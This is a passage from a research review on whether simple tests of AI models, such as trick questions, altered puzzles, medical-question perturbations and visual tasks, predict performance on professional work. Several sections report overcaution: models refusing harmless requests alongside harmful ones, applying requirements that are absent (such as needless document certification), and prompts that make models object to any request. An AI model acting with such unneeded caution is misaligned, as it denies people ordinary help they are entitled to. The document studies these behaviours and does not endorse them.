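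Someone choosing between this month's leading models needs the adjusted correlation. The raw correlation is enough for choosing between a model from 2024 and one from 2026, because the newer model is probably better at both the simple test and the job, but the release dates would also be enough for that choice.

#### What happens among similar models

The correlation is also lower among models with similar simple-test scores. Suppose scores on a simple test and performance on a job correlate at 0.73 across all models, with a straight-line relationship and the same scatter everywhere. The correlation falls to 0.47 among models whose simple-test scores are half as spread out, and to 0.26 among those whose scores are a quarter as spread out. Even a strong correlation over the full history of SimpleBench would therefore help little in choosing between the current leaders.

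Krakauer's results are consistent with this. On four of the tests, the average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that general ability became less dominant when models began to reason at length before answering. He may be right, but four models are too few to show it, and scores close to the maximum would also weaken the correlations.

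#### Misleading evidence of specialisation

Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one.

The method itself produces most of that average. When five tests have almost equal weights, removing the first component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, the correlations would average −0.25 even if no model were specialised.

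The differences between pairs of tests are more informative. After the first component was removed, GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, correlated at +0.53 with HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but at −0.80 with GPQA Diamond. This weakly suggests that scores on easy questions provide information about routine coding that scores on hard science questions don't. The pattern could also arise because the stronger models scored close to the maximum on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

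### Do commonsense tests add anything?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tests claim (d) most directly. It covers four *commonsense tests*, which have questions about everyday objects, events and people. These are the closest tests to simple tests in this kind of research. In WinoGrande, the model reads a sentence with a blank and picks which of two people or things in the sentence belongs there. The others cover how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag), how people react to one another (Social IQA) and how to use physical objects (Physical IQA).

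Researchers had found faults in all four tests and published reworked versions, either by removing bad questions or by rewording them. Gevers and Daelemans, who had helped to write one of these versions, included all four. They ran 23 open models from six families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on all eight tests and on eight further tasks:

- **Social and emotional:** interpreting emotions, classifying sarcasm, and working out what someone with outdated information will believe (False Beliefs).
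- **Language in context:** recognising what a speaker implies, what a sentence takes for granted, and when a remark is really a request.
- **Events and objects:** judging times in a conversation, and following how actions change physical objects in a short story (TRIP).

They also used three control tests, on grammar, graduate-level science and mathematics, to represent capability that has little to do with common sense.

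#### The raw correlations

Commonsense scores correlated clearly with two of the eight tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP. The correlation between WinoGrande and False Beliefs was 0.88. Commonsense scores also correlated positively with Sarcasm, but mainly under one of the two scoring methods. For four tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because eight tests and eight tasks make 64 pairs, about three of which would look significant by chance. On the task about what speakers imply, several correlations were significantly negative, so models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse.

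Anyone using these tests to choose a model would often have chosen badly. Across all comparisons, a model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected difference among 23 models would be 7.7 places.

Reworking the simple tests to remove faults did not make them better at predicting scores on other tests. Three of the reworked tests ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

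#### After controlling for capability

Gevers and Daelemans then calculated partial correlations, holding constant each model's size, family and scores on the control tests. None of the correlations remained significant after the correction for multiple comparisons. On its face, this counts against claim (d).

The test was weak, though, because it controlled for six families and several other variables with only 23 models. Even before the correction, a controlled correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. Some estimates were still large, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP. The result is compatible with commonsense tests adding nothing or adding a useful amount on some tasks.

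#### Predicting an unfamiliar family

In their last analysis, they fitted a formula to five of the families and used it to predict the scores of models in the sixth, then repeated this for each family. They compared a formula based on size and control tests with one that also used commonsense scores. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for predictions worse than that.

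Adding commonsense scores raised *R*² for accuracy on TRIP from about 0.04 to 0.45, and on False Beliefs from about −0.28 to 0.48. Part of the second gain comes from the poor starting point, since the first formula, based on model size and control tests, predicted worse than guessing the average. Predictions also improved for the task about what sentences take for granted, where *R*² reached 0.24. They improved under only one of the two scoring methods for three other tasks, and remained worse than guessing the average for emotions and sarcasm.

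These gains are the best available evidence for claim (d), but the evidence is modest. The figures are for the best of several formulas, which inflates them, and there were only six families to predict. The gains do not contradict the partial correlations, because the formulas combined several commonsense tests into one score, which reduces noise, and did not hold the family constant.

Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP may have been easier to predict because they resemble the commonsense tests. In both, a model picks the option that fits a described situation. Tests correlated slightly less well with tasks from the same subject area than with tasks from other areas.

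#### How far this applies to work

The eight tasks are themselves multiple-choice tests, not real work such as writing a report. The researchers looked at which option each model assigned the highest probability, so the models didn't write anything. This makes the comparison uniform, but it leaves out the reasoning that current models do before they answer.

Some of the tasks are also very short. The one on emotions has 31 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Scores this imprecise are hard for any test to predict. The models include OPT, from 2022, and Pythia, from early 2023, and even the newest families, such as Qwen 2.5, are well behind the leading models of 2026. Among weak models, a commonsense score may mostly show which ones understand the question, a distinction that is no longer useful among the best models.

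### Labels and answer formats

Subject matter also had a weak effect in a study of larger and more varied models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed 48 of them. They labelled each test with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. For most capability labels, tests with the same label agreed no more than tests with different labels. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another, both among models released before October 2024 and among later ones.

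BBQ, one of the bias tests, contains questions much like trick questions. An example is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", for which the correct option is "Not answerable". A stereotype suggests John, but nothing in the text supports that answer. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Success on these easy questions therefore seems to depend partly on whatever reasoning tests measure. This is consistent with the weight of SimpleBench on Epoch's first component.

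When the researchers predicted how strongly two tests correlate, a shared answer format had about twice the effect of a shared concept label. The clearest division was between tests in which another AI model grades free-form answers and all other tests. When the analysis distinguished only these two groups, a shared concept label no longer predicted a stronger correlation.

SimpleBench is multiple-choice, so some of its agreement with other multiple-choice tests may come from the shared format. That part of the agreement would not carry over to the documents and conversations that make up much real work. Desai and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their results do not show how well any format predicts the work of agents. They also did not control for general ability, which could account for much of the overlap between labels.

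In their safety tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high score on a test of refusing harmful requests can therefore predict worse service for a buyer who counts unnecessary refusals as failures.

### Tests that imitate paid work

Zhu analysed the tests closest to real-world use. He selected 12 tests from a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard dated 6 July 2026. He calls four of them economic: GDPval, two tests in which agents serve customers or carry out banking tasks, and one in which agents work through a command line. The other eight cover academic knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the two that failed.

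Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. This suggests that exam scores help predict performance on simulated work, at least across this range of models.

Zhu then checked in two ways whether the economic tests measure anything the other tests don't, and the results differed. One check was a structural test for a separate factor shared by the economic tests, and it showed only one factor in the whole set. The second component had a size of 0.91, where the average component is 1, and it would have needed to reach 1.57 to stand out from random data.

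The predictive analysis held out one economic test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven explained 77.1% of the variation. Splitting them into three factors raised this to 80.8%, an improvement clearly greater than zero. The three factors improved predictions with the two linear methods, which fitted best, but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees. They also improved predictions for the eight non-economic tests, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

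These answers are compatible because a factor has to be large to stand out from chance in 96 rows of data, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be reliable if it appears across many models. The absence of a separate "common sense factor" would therefore not settle claim (d), since a simple test could still improve predictions slightly.

None of Zhu's 12 tests is a simple test. He considered one test with images, a set of university-level questions, and left it out of the main analysis because too few models had a score. His results indicate how much a simple test could add to predictions of economic scores. Three factors left about 19% of the variation in those scores unexplained, and some of that is random error that no test could predict.

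An additional test may improve predictions more than Zhu's results suggest. When he predicted scores on one economic test, the eleven tests he used included the other three economic tests. A buyer who had only academic scores would probably make worse predictions and gain more from an additional test. Release date and scale alone explained about 46% of the variation, so a good part of the 77% can be explained without any test.

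Zhu also describes a study by Wan and colleagues, who wrote tests for particular occupations and compared them with general tests as predictors of GDPval scores. The occupational tests did as well or better in most comparisons. The study covered only ten models, but like the results for False Beliefs and TRIP, it indicates that a test predicts best when it resembles the task.

### The missing direct comparison

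Epoch AI's collection of scores includes the simple tests SimpleBench and VPCT, as well as GDPval, METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index, a test of digital work projects, so much of the data for a direct comparison is in one place. A search found no study that correlates a simple test with any of the last three, although one may exist.

Epoch's index already contains both the simple tests and the work-like tests, so a researcher using it to measure general capability in such a study would have to recalculate it without the two being compared. The researcher would also need to use models released within a short period or adjust for release date.

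The main obstacle is likely to be the small number of models. A study needs about 30 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 between a simple test and a work-like test, with general capability held constant. It needs about 86 models to detect a correlation of 0.3, and about 195 for 0.2. Zhu's copy of the leaderboard had GDPval scores for 117 configurations, but many of these were the same model at different settings. A study with the present data could therefore detect a large contribution from simple tests but would probably miss a small one.

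Even a clear result would describe performance on tests, which may differ from performance in real jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test of professional tasks. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Such tasks may include few of the requests that only look routine, which the shared-cause argument depends on. A weak correlation between simple tests and these professional tests would therefore not rule out a stronger one between simple tests and everyday work.

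## Controlled experiments, from altered puzzles to professional tasks

Testing claim (b), that whatever causes a simple failure also causes errors at work, requires experiments that change one thing in a question and keep the rest the same. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this with trick questions and altered puzzles. Studies that make similar changes to professional material mostly use medical questions.

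### What makes models say "walk"

The car-wash question spread on social media in February 2026, after a user reported that four chat assistants had all advised walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the question, reports that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Li and colleagues began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because researchers can read the exact probability of each answer from them. They scored each prompt by subtracting the log probability of "drive" from the log probability of "walk", so a positive score means that the model favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six wordings of the question. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby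 tyre shop. Over all three errands, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the coffee-shop score in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The purpose of the trip only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

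car-wash score ≈ coffee-shop score at the same distance − a constant

At short distances the constant was too small to outweigh the preference for walking. The six models switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 prompts right, but its curve had the same shape. It passed because its scores favoured walking only weakly to begin with. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, it scored just 0.9 in favour of walking. Changing the destination to a car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, leaving about −1.6, or odds of roughly five to one for driving.

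Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the purpose with other text. Replacing the distance moved every model towards driving, while replacing the purpose had smaller and inconsistent effects. Distance had 9 to 38 times the effect of purpose under one replacement method and 1.2 to 19 times under another, so the researchers treat this result as qualitative and rely on the curves.

A broader test supports the same explanation. The researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue for 19 everyday scenarios. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

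These results suggest that the models gave a prominent detail more weight than a requirement the question left unstated, which is a different cause from the one behind failures on altered puzzles. Most of the seven models came out before the car-wash question was well known, so they are very unlikely to have been repeating the answer to a famous original. Many work requests also leave requirements unstated, so this cause is more relevant to work than memorised puzzles are.

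### Does the answer change when the requirement goes away?

A model can answer "drive" because the car has to be there or because it tends to choose driving in general. To distinguish the two, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios, with only a few words changed within each pair. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. Human raters confirmed that each change reversed the better choice. Ten models then chose between two labelled actions seven times per scenario.

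| Model | Followed the requirement when it applied | Followed it when it did not apply | Average accuracy over both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

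*Six of the ten models. The raters' figures are optimistic, because their answers also decided which scenarios the researchers kept.*

All ten models made more errors by applying a requirement that was absent than by missing one that was present. Ordinary trick questions detect only missed requirements, so an overly cautious model can score well on them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the versions with a requirement but fourth across both versions combined. At work, needless caution also causes problems, for example when an assistant tells a customer to have a document certified even though the office accepts a plain copy.

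Models available in July 2026 also still had the original weakness. In scenarios like the car wash, where something has to be physically present, they followed the requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 did so in 47% of attempts. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

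#### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a related failure with 1,145 requests involving plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation, but the model has to point out the problem instead. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. The researchers revised the requests until a strong model failed them, and they say the scores do not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

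Models objected less often the more numbers a request contained, but lack of knowledge was rarely the cause. For four of the models, the researchers took cases in which the model had mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway, and asked it about the underlying fact on its own. Each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of its cases.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising a problem, but that figure excludes every response in which the model recognised the problem and properly objected. Their other figures imply that, with those responses included, GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the cases where it recognised a problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 17%. Even the lower rates matter for agents, because a warning in an agent's notes does not help if the agent continues with the plan.

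### Prompts that fix the question

Professional users could avoid a simple failure if a prompt can remove it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for such a prompt after noticing that an interview-coaching product answered "drive" when other assistants said "walk". Jo tested parts of the product's instructions in different combinations on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Instructions to the model | Correct answers out of 20 |
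|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| An expert role | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and a four-step structure | 17 |
| Role, structure and facts | 19 |
| Role, structure, facts and further background | 20 |

The four-step structure tells the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. When the prompt contained only the role and this structure, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, helped much less. As in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the model could have the right information and still answer wrongly.

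With only 20 attempts, a result of 17 successes is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Every attempt also used the same car wash question, so the structure might not help much with other questions.

The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tried the structure on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the structure was in a ten-line prompt, the model was right 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100. When it was in the product's current prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

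Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for making the model state a conclusion before reasoning. One response began by recommending walking, then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there. The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test the prompt with only those instructions removed. The long prompt also included an instruction to speak as a job candidate, which may have affected the model's answers. Jo also did not run Sonnet 4.6 without the structure, so the newer model might have answered correctly without it.

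Still, the result counts against the testing-conditions argument, which holds that professional users can avoid many simple failures, because a real product's instructions were associated with far more failures than a short test prompt. A company therefore learns more from testing a model inside its own product, with its own instructions, than from anyone's results with a bare prompt.

#### Fixes that only make models more cautious

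Jo never asked a version of the question where "walk" was the right answer, such as one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so a prompt that made the model always say "drive" would have looked like a complete success.

Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three general prompts on four models with their paired scenarios. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, with a gain of four percentage points for DeepSeek R1. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. This hardly changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy on real requirements, but it made the model apply absent requirements 31 points more often, a harm that a test made only of trick questions would have missed.

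Wu and colleagues found that all three prompts they tested made two models object to impossible requests more often. Every request in the test was impossible, so the improvement may partly reflect the models becoming more likely to object to any request.

The grading can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their scenarios. When the grading instructions mentioned the requirement, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to scenarios where the requirement did not apply. With neutral instructions, its grades matched the answer key on all 480 responses. Companies that use one AI model to check another's work could introduce this kind of error.

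### Altered puzzles and memory

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles for *Phantom Recall* and tested eleven models on them. In one, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet. The usual explanation is that the river is frozen, but this version is set on a hot day, and the model has to say whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

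The researchers report near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. The table shows their human-marked results for the six closed models on the altered puzzles. It also shows how four of these models scored on the easy puzzle versions by Malek and colleagues.

| Model | *Phantom Recall*, altered puzzles | Malek and colleagues, easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 62.9% |
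| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% | 19.6% |

The two tests ranked the four shared models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tests measure a specific weakness, because the models that scored higher were also newer and generally more capable. Some altered riddles may also be harder than intended. The bald-dog question was originally an open question about how the dog did it, and was one of 43 that the researchers rewrote to leave fewer possible answers.

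Malek and colleagues examined the cause more directly by having four people read the models' solutions to the easy versions and mark any material that belonged to the famous original. They found such material in 63 of GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers, 32 of o1's 39 and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. That is about four fifths of each model's errors, although the models differed widely in how many errors they made. In 31 of its wrong answers, GPT-4o reproduced the original solution almost entirely. Together with the improvement when the researchers reworded the puzzles, these results are good evidence that memory of the originals is a cause of failure on altered puzzles.

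*GSM-Symbolic*, an early and often-cited experiment of this kind from 2024, changed the numbers in school arithmetic problems and added irrelevant information. Both changes lowered the scores of models that were common then but are now far out of date. In 2025, Malek and colleagues tested reasoning models on arithmetic stories with irrelevant sentences mixed in. In stories with four irrelevant people, 60 such sentences lowered o1's score from 40% to 25% and DeepSeek R1's from 65% to 25%. Each score comes from only 20 problems, which were harder than school arithmetic. None of these studies gives GSM-Symbolic scores for models from 2026, so the original result should not count as evidence about them.

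### The same changes in medical questions

Medical exam questions are well suited to testing for the effects of memorization because they are widely published and often follow set patterns. Researchers have altered them much as they have puzzles, by removing the familiar answer or adding irrelevant details.

#### Removing the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. A model that had worked out the original answer should choose the new option, because the original is no longer listed.

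All six models did worse. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models with such drops would be unreliable in clinics, where unfamiliar cases are common.

The drops are large, but the experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The change removes a familiar answer and also requires the model to reject every specific answer listed. A model might know the right treatment and still favour a specific option over "none". Asking the same questions without any options would help to distinguish these explanations, and would be closer to clinical work, where nobody supplies a list of answers. The researchers did not test doctors on the altered questions, so we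 do not know how much their scores would fall.

The published margins of error also need checking. They are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests they come from a set of 74 questions rather than the final 68.

*CLEAR* (2026) instead varied the number of wrong options in medical questions. It reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were over 90% accurate with one wrong option, and that each further wrong option lowered every model's accuracy. Guessing accounts for some of this drop. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly regardless of the number of options, and guessed on the rest, would score 90% with two options and 85% with four.

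#### Adding an irrelevant sentence

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) is the closest medical equivalent of the car-wash experiments. It inserted into each exam question one sentence that suggested a wrong answer but had no bearing on the patient. In one example, the sentence says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. A small Llama model had correctly answered "smudge cells" to the original question, but it answered "teardrop cells" when the sentence was added.

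They tested nine open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. Adding irrelevant sentences from an earlier test lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The researchers then had another AI model write many such sentences and kept the most misleading one for each question. These lowered accuracy by 19 to 32 points, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Because these sentences were chosen to mislead, the smaller drop is a better guide to the effect of ordinary irrelevant remarks. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 100 questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer.

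Models were misled even when they reasoned. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 57.0% when the most misleading sentences were added. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information changed accuracy on these questions by half a percentage point or less for the three models tested this way. In the parrot example, the Llama model described the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue. This closely resembles Wu and colleagues' test, in which some models identified a problem but continued anyway.

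Hong and colleagues also blocked *attention* to the added sentence in four of the models, which prevents a model from using that sentence when processing the rest of the question. Average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%. When the added sentence instead pointed to the correct answer, blocking attention lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 65.0%. Both results are close to the accuracy without an added sentence, which is strong evidence that the sentence itself caused the changes in accuracy.

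The misleading sentence often stood out in the models' internal representations. Hong and colleagues compared the representation of each sentence with that of the rest of the case. In 78% to 93% of the questions where an added sentence turned a right answer wrong, that sentence fitted the rest least well. They used this measure of fit to decide when to block a sentence. On three models, the method raised scores by 17 to 23 points on the misleading questions and lowered them by about two points on the unaltered ones. At least part of this weakness can therefore be repaired, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that buy a closed model do not have.

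These experiments show that a prominent but irrelevant detail can outweigh relevant information in professional material as well as in trick questions. This is the best support here for claim (b). But the models are small, the sentences are artificial, and exam questions differ from a doctor's notes about a patient.

#### Larger models and more realistic changes

Larger models appear to be more resistant. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) shows that adding unrelated earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, to medical image tasks lowered accuracy from 84% to 80% for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and from 85% to 71% for its successor, MedGemma 1.5. The leading general models were the most robust, and their correct answers seldom changed. Hospital records are normally long and full of unrelated reports, so this test is more realistic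 than one that adds jokes about parrots. The results are also a reason not to apply findings from small open models to the leading ones.

The newer MedGemma was the less robust of the two, though both were about equally accurate without the added reports. A buyer who compared only their ordinary scores would have missed a ten-point difference.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written and found, in *The Medium is the Message*, that non-clinical information in a message affects the treatment models recommend. Gourabathina told MIT News that models are often trained and tested on exam questions but used for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

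*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) adds the comparison with clinicians that Bedi and colleagues lacked, because clinicians judged altered cases too. When the patient's gender or the style of writing changed but the clinical content did not, models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. Human judgement also varies, so only the models' additional variation counts against them.

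A changed recommendation is not always an error, however, because a model could switch between two reasonable treatments without harming anyone. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to know how often the new recommendation was worse.

### Code and data analysis

None of the experiments described so far altered code or data tables. Similar tests on these materials are easy to design, and others may have run them, but the medical results cannot replace them.

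For code, a researcher could rename the variables in a program, which leaves the logic unchanged, like turning the chameleons into football fans. They could also add a comment describing something the code no longer does, which is more like the parrot because it points to a wrong conclusion. For data analysis, they could add a column of forecast revenue beside the actual revenue and ask for last year's sales. As with the car wash, the researcher should also include a version in which the comment is accurate or the forecast is the right column, to catch models that have simply learned to distrust comments and forecasts.

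A weakness that hardly affects finished software could do real damage in a spreadsheet, even if the model is misled equally often in both. If an agent relies on a false code comment, a failed check may reveal the mistake when the program runs, but an agent that adds up the wrong column in a spreadsheet gets a plausible total and no error message.

### Do the same models do worst on puzzles and at work?

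If the shared-cause argument is right, models whose scores drop the most on altered puzzles should tend to drop the most on altered professional tasks. None of these papers tests the same models on both, but four models appear in both the puzzle study by Malek and colleagues and the medical study by Bedi and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Drop on easy versions of puzzles | Drop on medical questions, from Bedi and colleagues' table | The same, from their text |
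|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 28 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 points | 26 points | 34 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 points | 34 points | 37 points |
| GPT-4o | 56 points | 37 points | 26 points |

The medical study's table and text give different figures for three of the models. The four models rank in the same order on both drops using the table's figures, a rank correlation of 1, but the correlation is 0.4 using the text's. The table lists the models in order of increasing drop, so the researchers may have renumbered them in the table without changing the text, or the text may be wrong.

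Either way, DeepSeek R1 has the smallest drop on both tests, and it is the only one of the four models trained to reason at length before answering. The two results could therefore agree because reasoning helps in general, even if puzzles and medical questions don't expose the same specific weakness.

Two tests inspired by the car wash question rank the same four models differently. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took both the paired scenarios of Li and colleagues and the impossible requests of Wu and colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first of the four on the scenarios and last on the requests, while GPT-5.4 came last on the scenarios and second on the requests. The rank correlation is −0.8. Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat failure on questions like the car wash as a single trait.

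Differences in caution may explain part of the disagreement. Of these four models, GPT-5.4 was the most likely to apply a requirement that was absent. That lowered its score on the paired scenarios but would not have lowered it on the impossible requests, where objecting was always right. The formats also differ, with models choosing between two actions in one test and answering freely in the other.

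One small model, Qwen3-8B, did badly in both the car-wash and medical experiments. It was among the six that favoured walking to the car wash. With its reasoning mode off, it also lost more points on both of Hong and colleagues' sets of irrelevant sentences than any other model they tested. A single model cannot establish a correlation, but researchers could use this one to test the mechanism by blocking its attention to the distance in the car-wash question, as Hong and colleagues did with the parrot. If the model then chose driving for the car wash but still chose walking for a gift card, the same kind of distraction would explain both failures. If it chose driving for both, blocking the distance would only have removed its reason to walk.

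## Perceptual tests and work that depends on vision

Reading a screen, chart, form or scan takes some of the same skills as a perceptual test, such as counting, judging position and following a line. Trick questions and altered puzzles have much less in common with office work. If failures on simple tasks predict errors at work, the connection should therefore be easiest to find in work that depends on vision. But work with images also takes planning, memory and knowledge, and an agent can fail for lack of any of them.

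### How a model takes in an image

A language model processes vectors, which are lists of numbers, so software first has to convert an image into vectors. In the usual design, it cuts the image into square patches. For example, an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A network called a *vision encoder* turns the patches into vectors that describe what each patch contains and how it relates to the rest of the image. A *projection layer* converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the model processes them together with the question.

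If the software shrinks a large scan, small print may disappear before the encoder receives it. The encoder also usually processes the image without the question, so it can't prioritize the part the question is about. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) expected this to cause errors about the exact size and position of shapes, which are hard to describe in words.

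However, their results suggest that the language model itself caused many of the errors. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that multiplies each number in the vectors by a weight and adds up the results. Using the vectors from two small open models, the probe solved two tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy: judging whether two circles touched or overlapped, and counting how often two lines crossed. The encoder had therefore kept information that the language model failed to use. But the probe's task was easier because it learned to answer only one question at a time. Larger models may also fail for other reasons.

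*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also suggests that perception depends on processing after the encoder. It reports that models did better on perception questions when the image information inside their language models distinguished objects more accurately.

A model can also lose details when it reasons about an image in words. One example in *BabyVision*, a perceptual test (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), is a picture in which tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's path in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped the blue and green bins in its answer. The researchers argue that words are too coarse to keep track of a curve. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the model's written reasoning, which may not show how it reached its answer.

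### Perceptual tests from 2024 to 2026

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built BlindTest, seven tasks with simple shapes. Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58.1%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.8%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test this. The models averaged 87% on judging whether two circles touched or overlapped, but only 39% on counting overlapping circles. Some reached nearly 100% on simplified versions with more space between the shapes or letters. Image size made little difference when the models counted line crossings, so low resolution is unlikely to explain those errors.

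*Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) replied that questioning the models differently could considerably improve their results on simple geometry, but it found no statistically significant improvement in counting.

BabyVision has 388 questions of 22 types, based on tests and textbooks for children under 12. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered every question.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
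|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Count matching patterns | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Trace lines through crossings ("Lines Observation") | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Find which items a line connects | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score but did worse than GPT-5.2 at finding which items a line connects. Judging by the published percentages, this task had only 19 questions and the other line-tracing task had nine, so the differences on single tasks are uncertain. These differences are still a reason not to treat an overall visual score as a measure of every visual skill.

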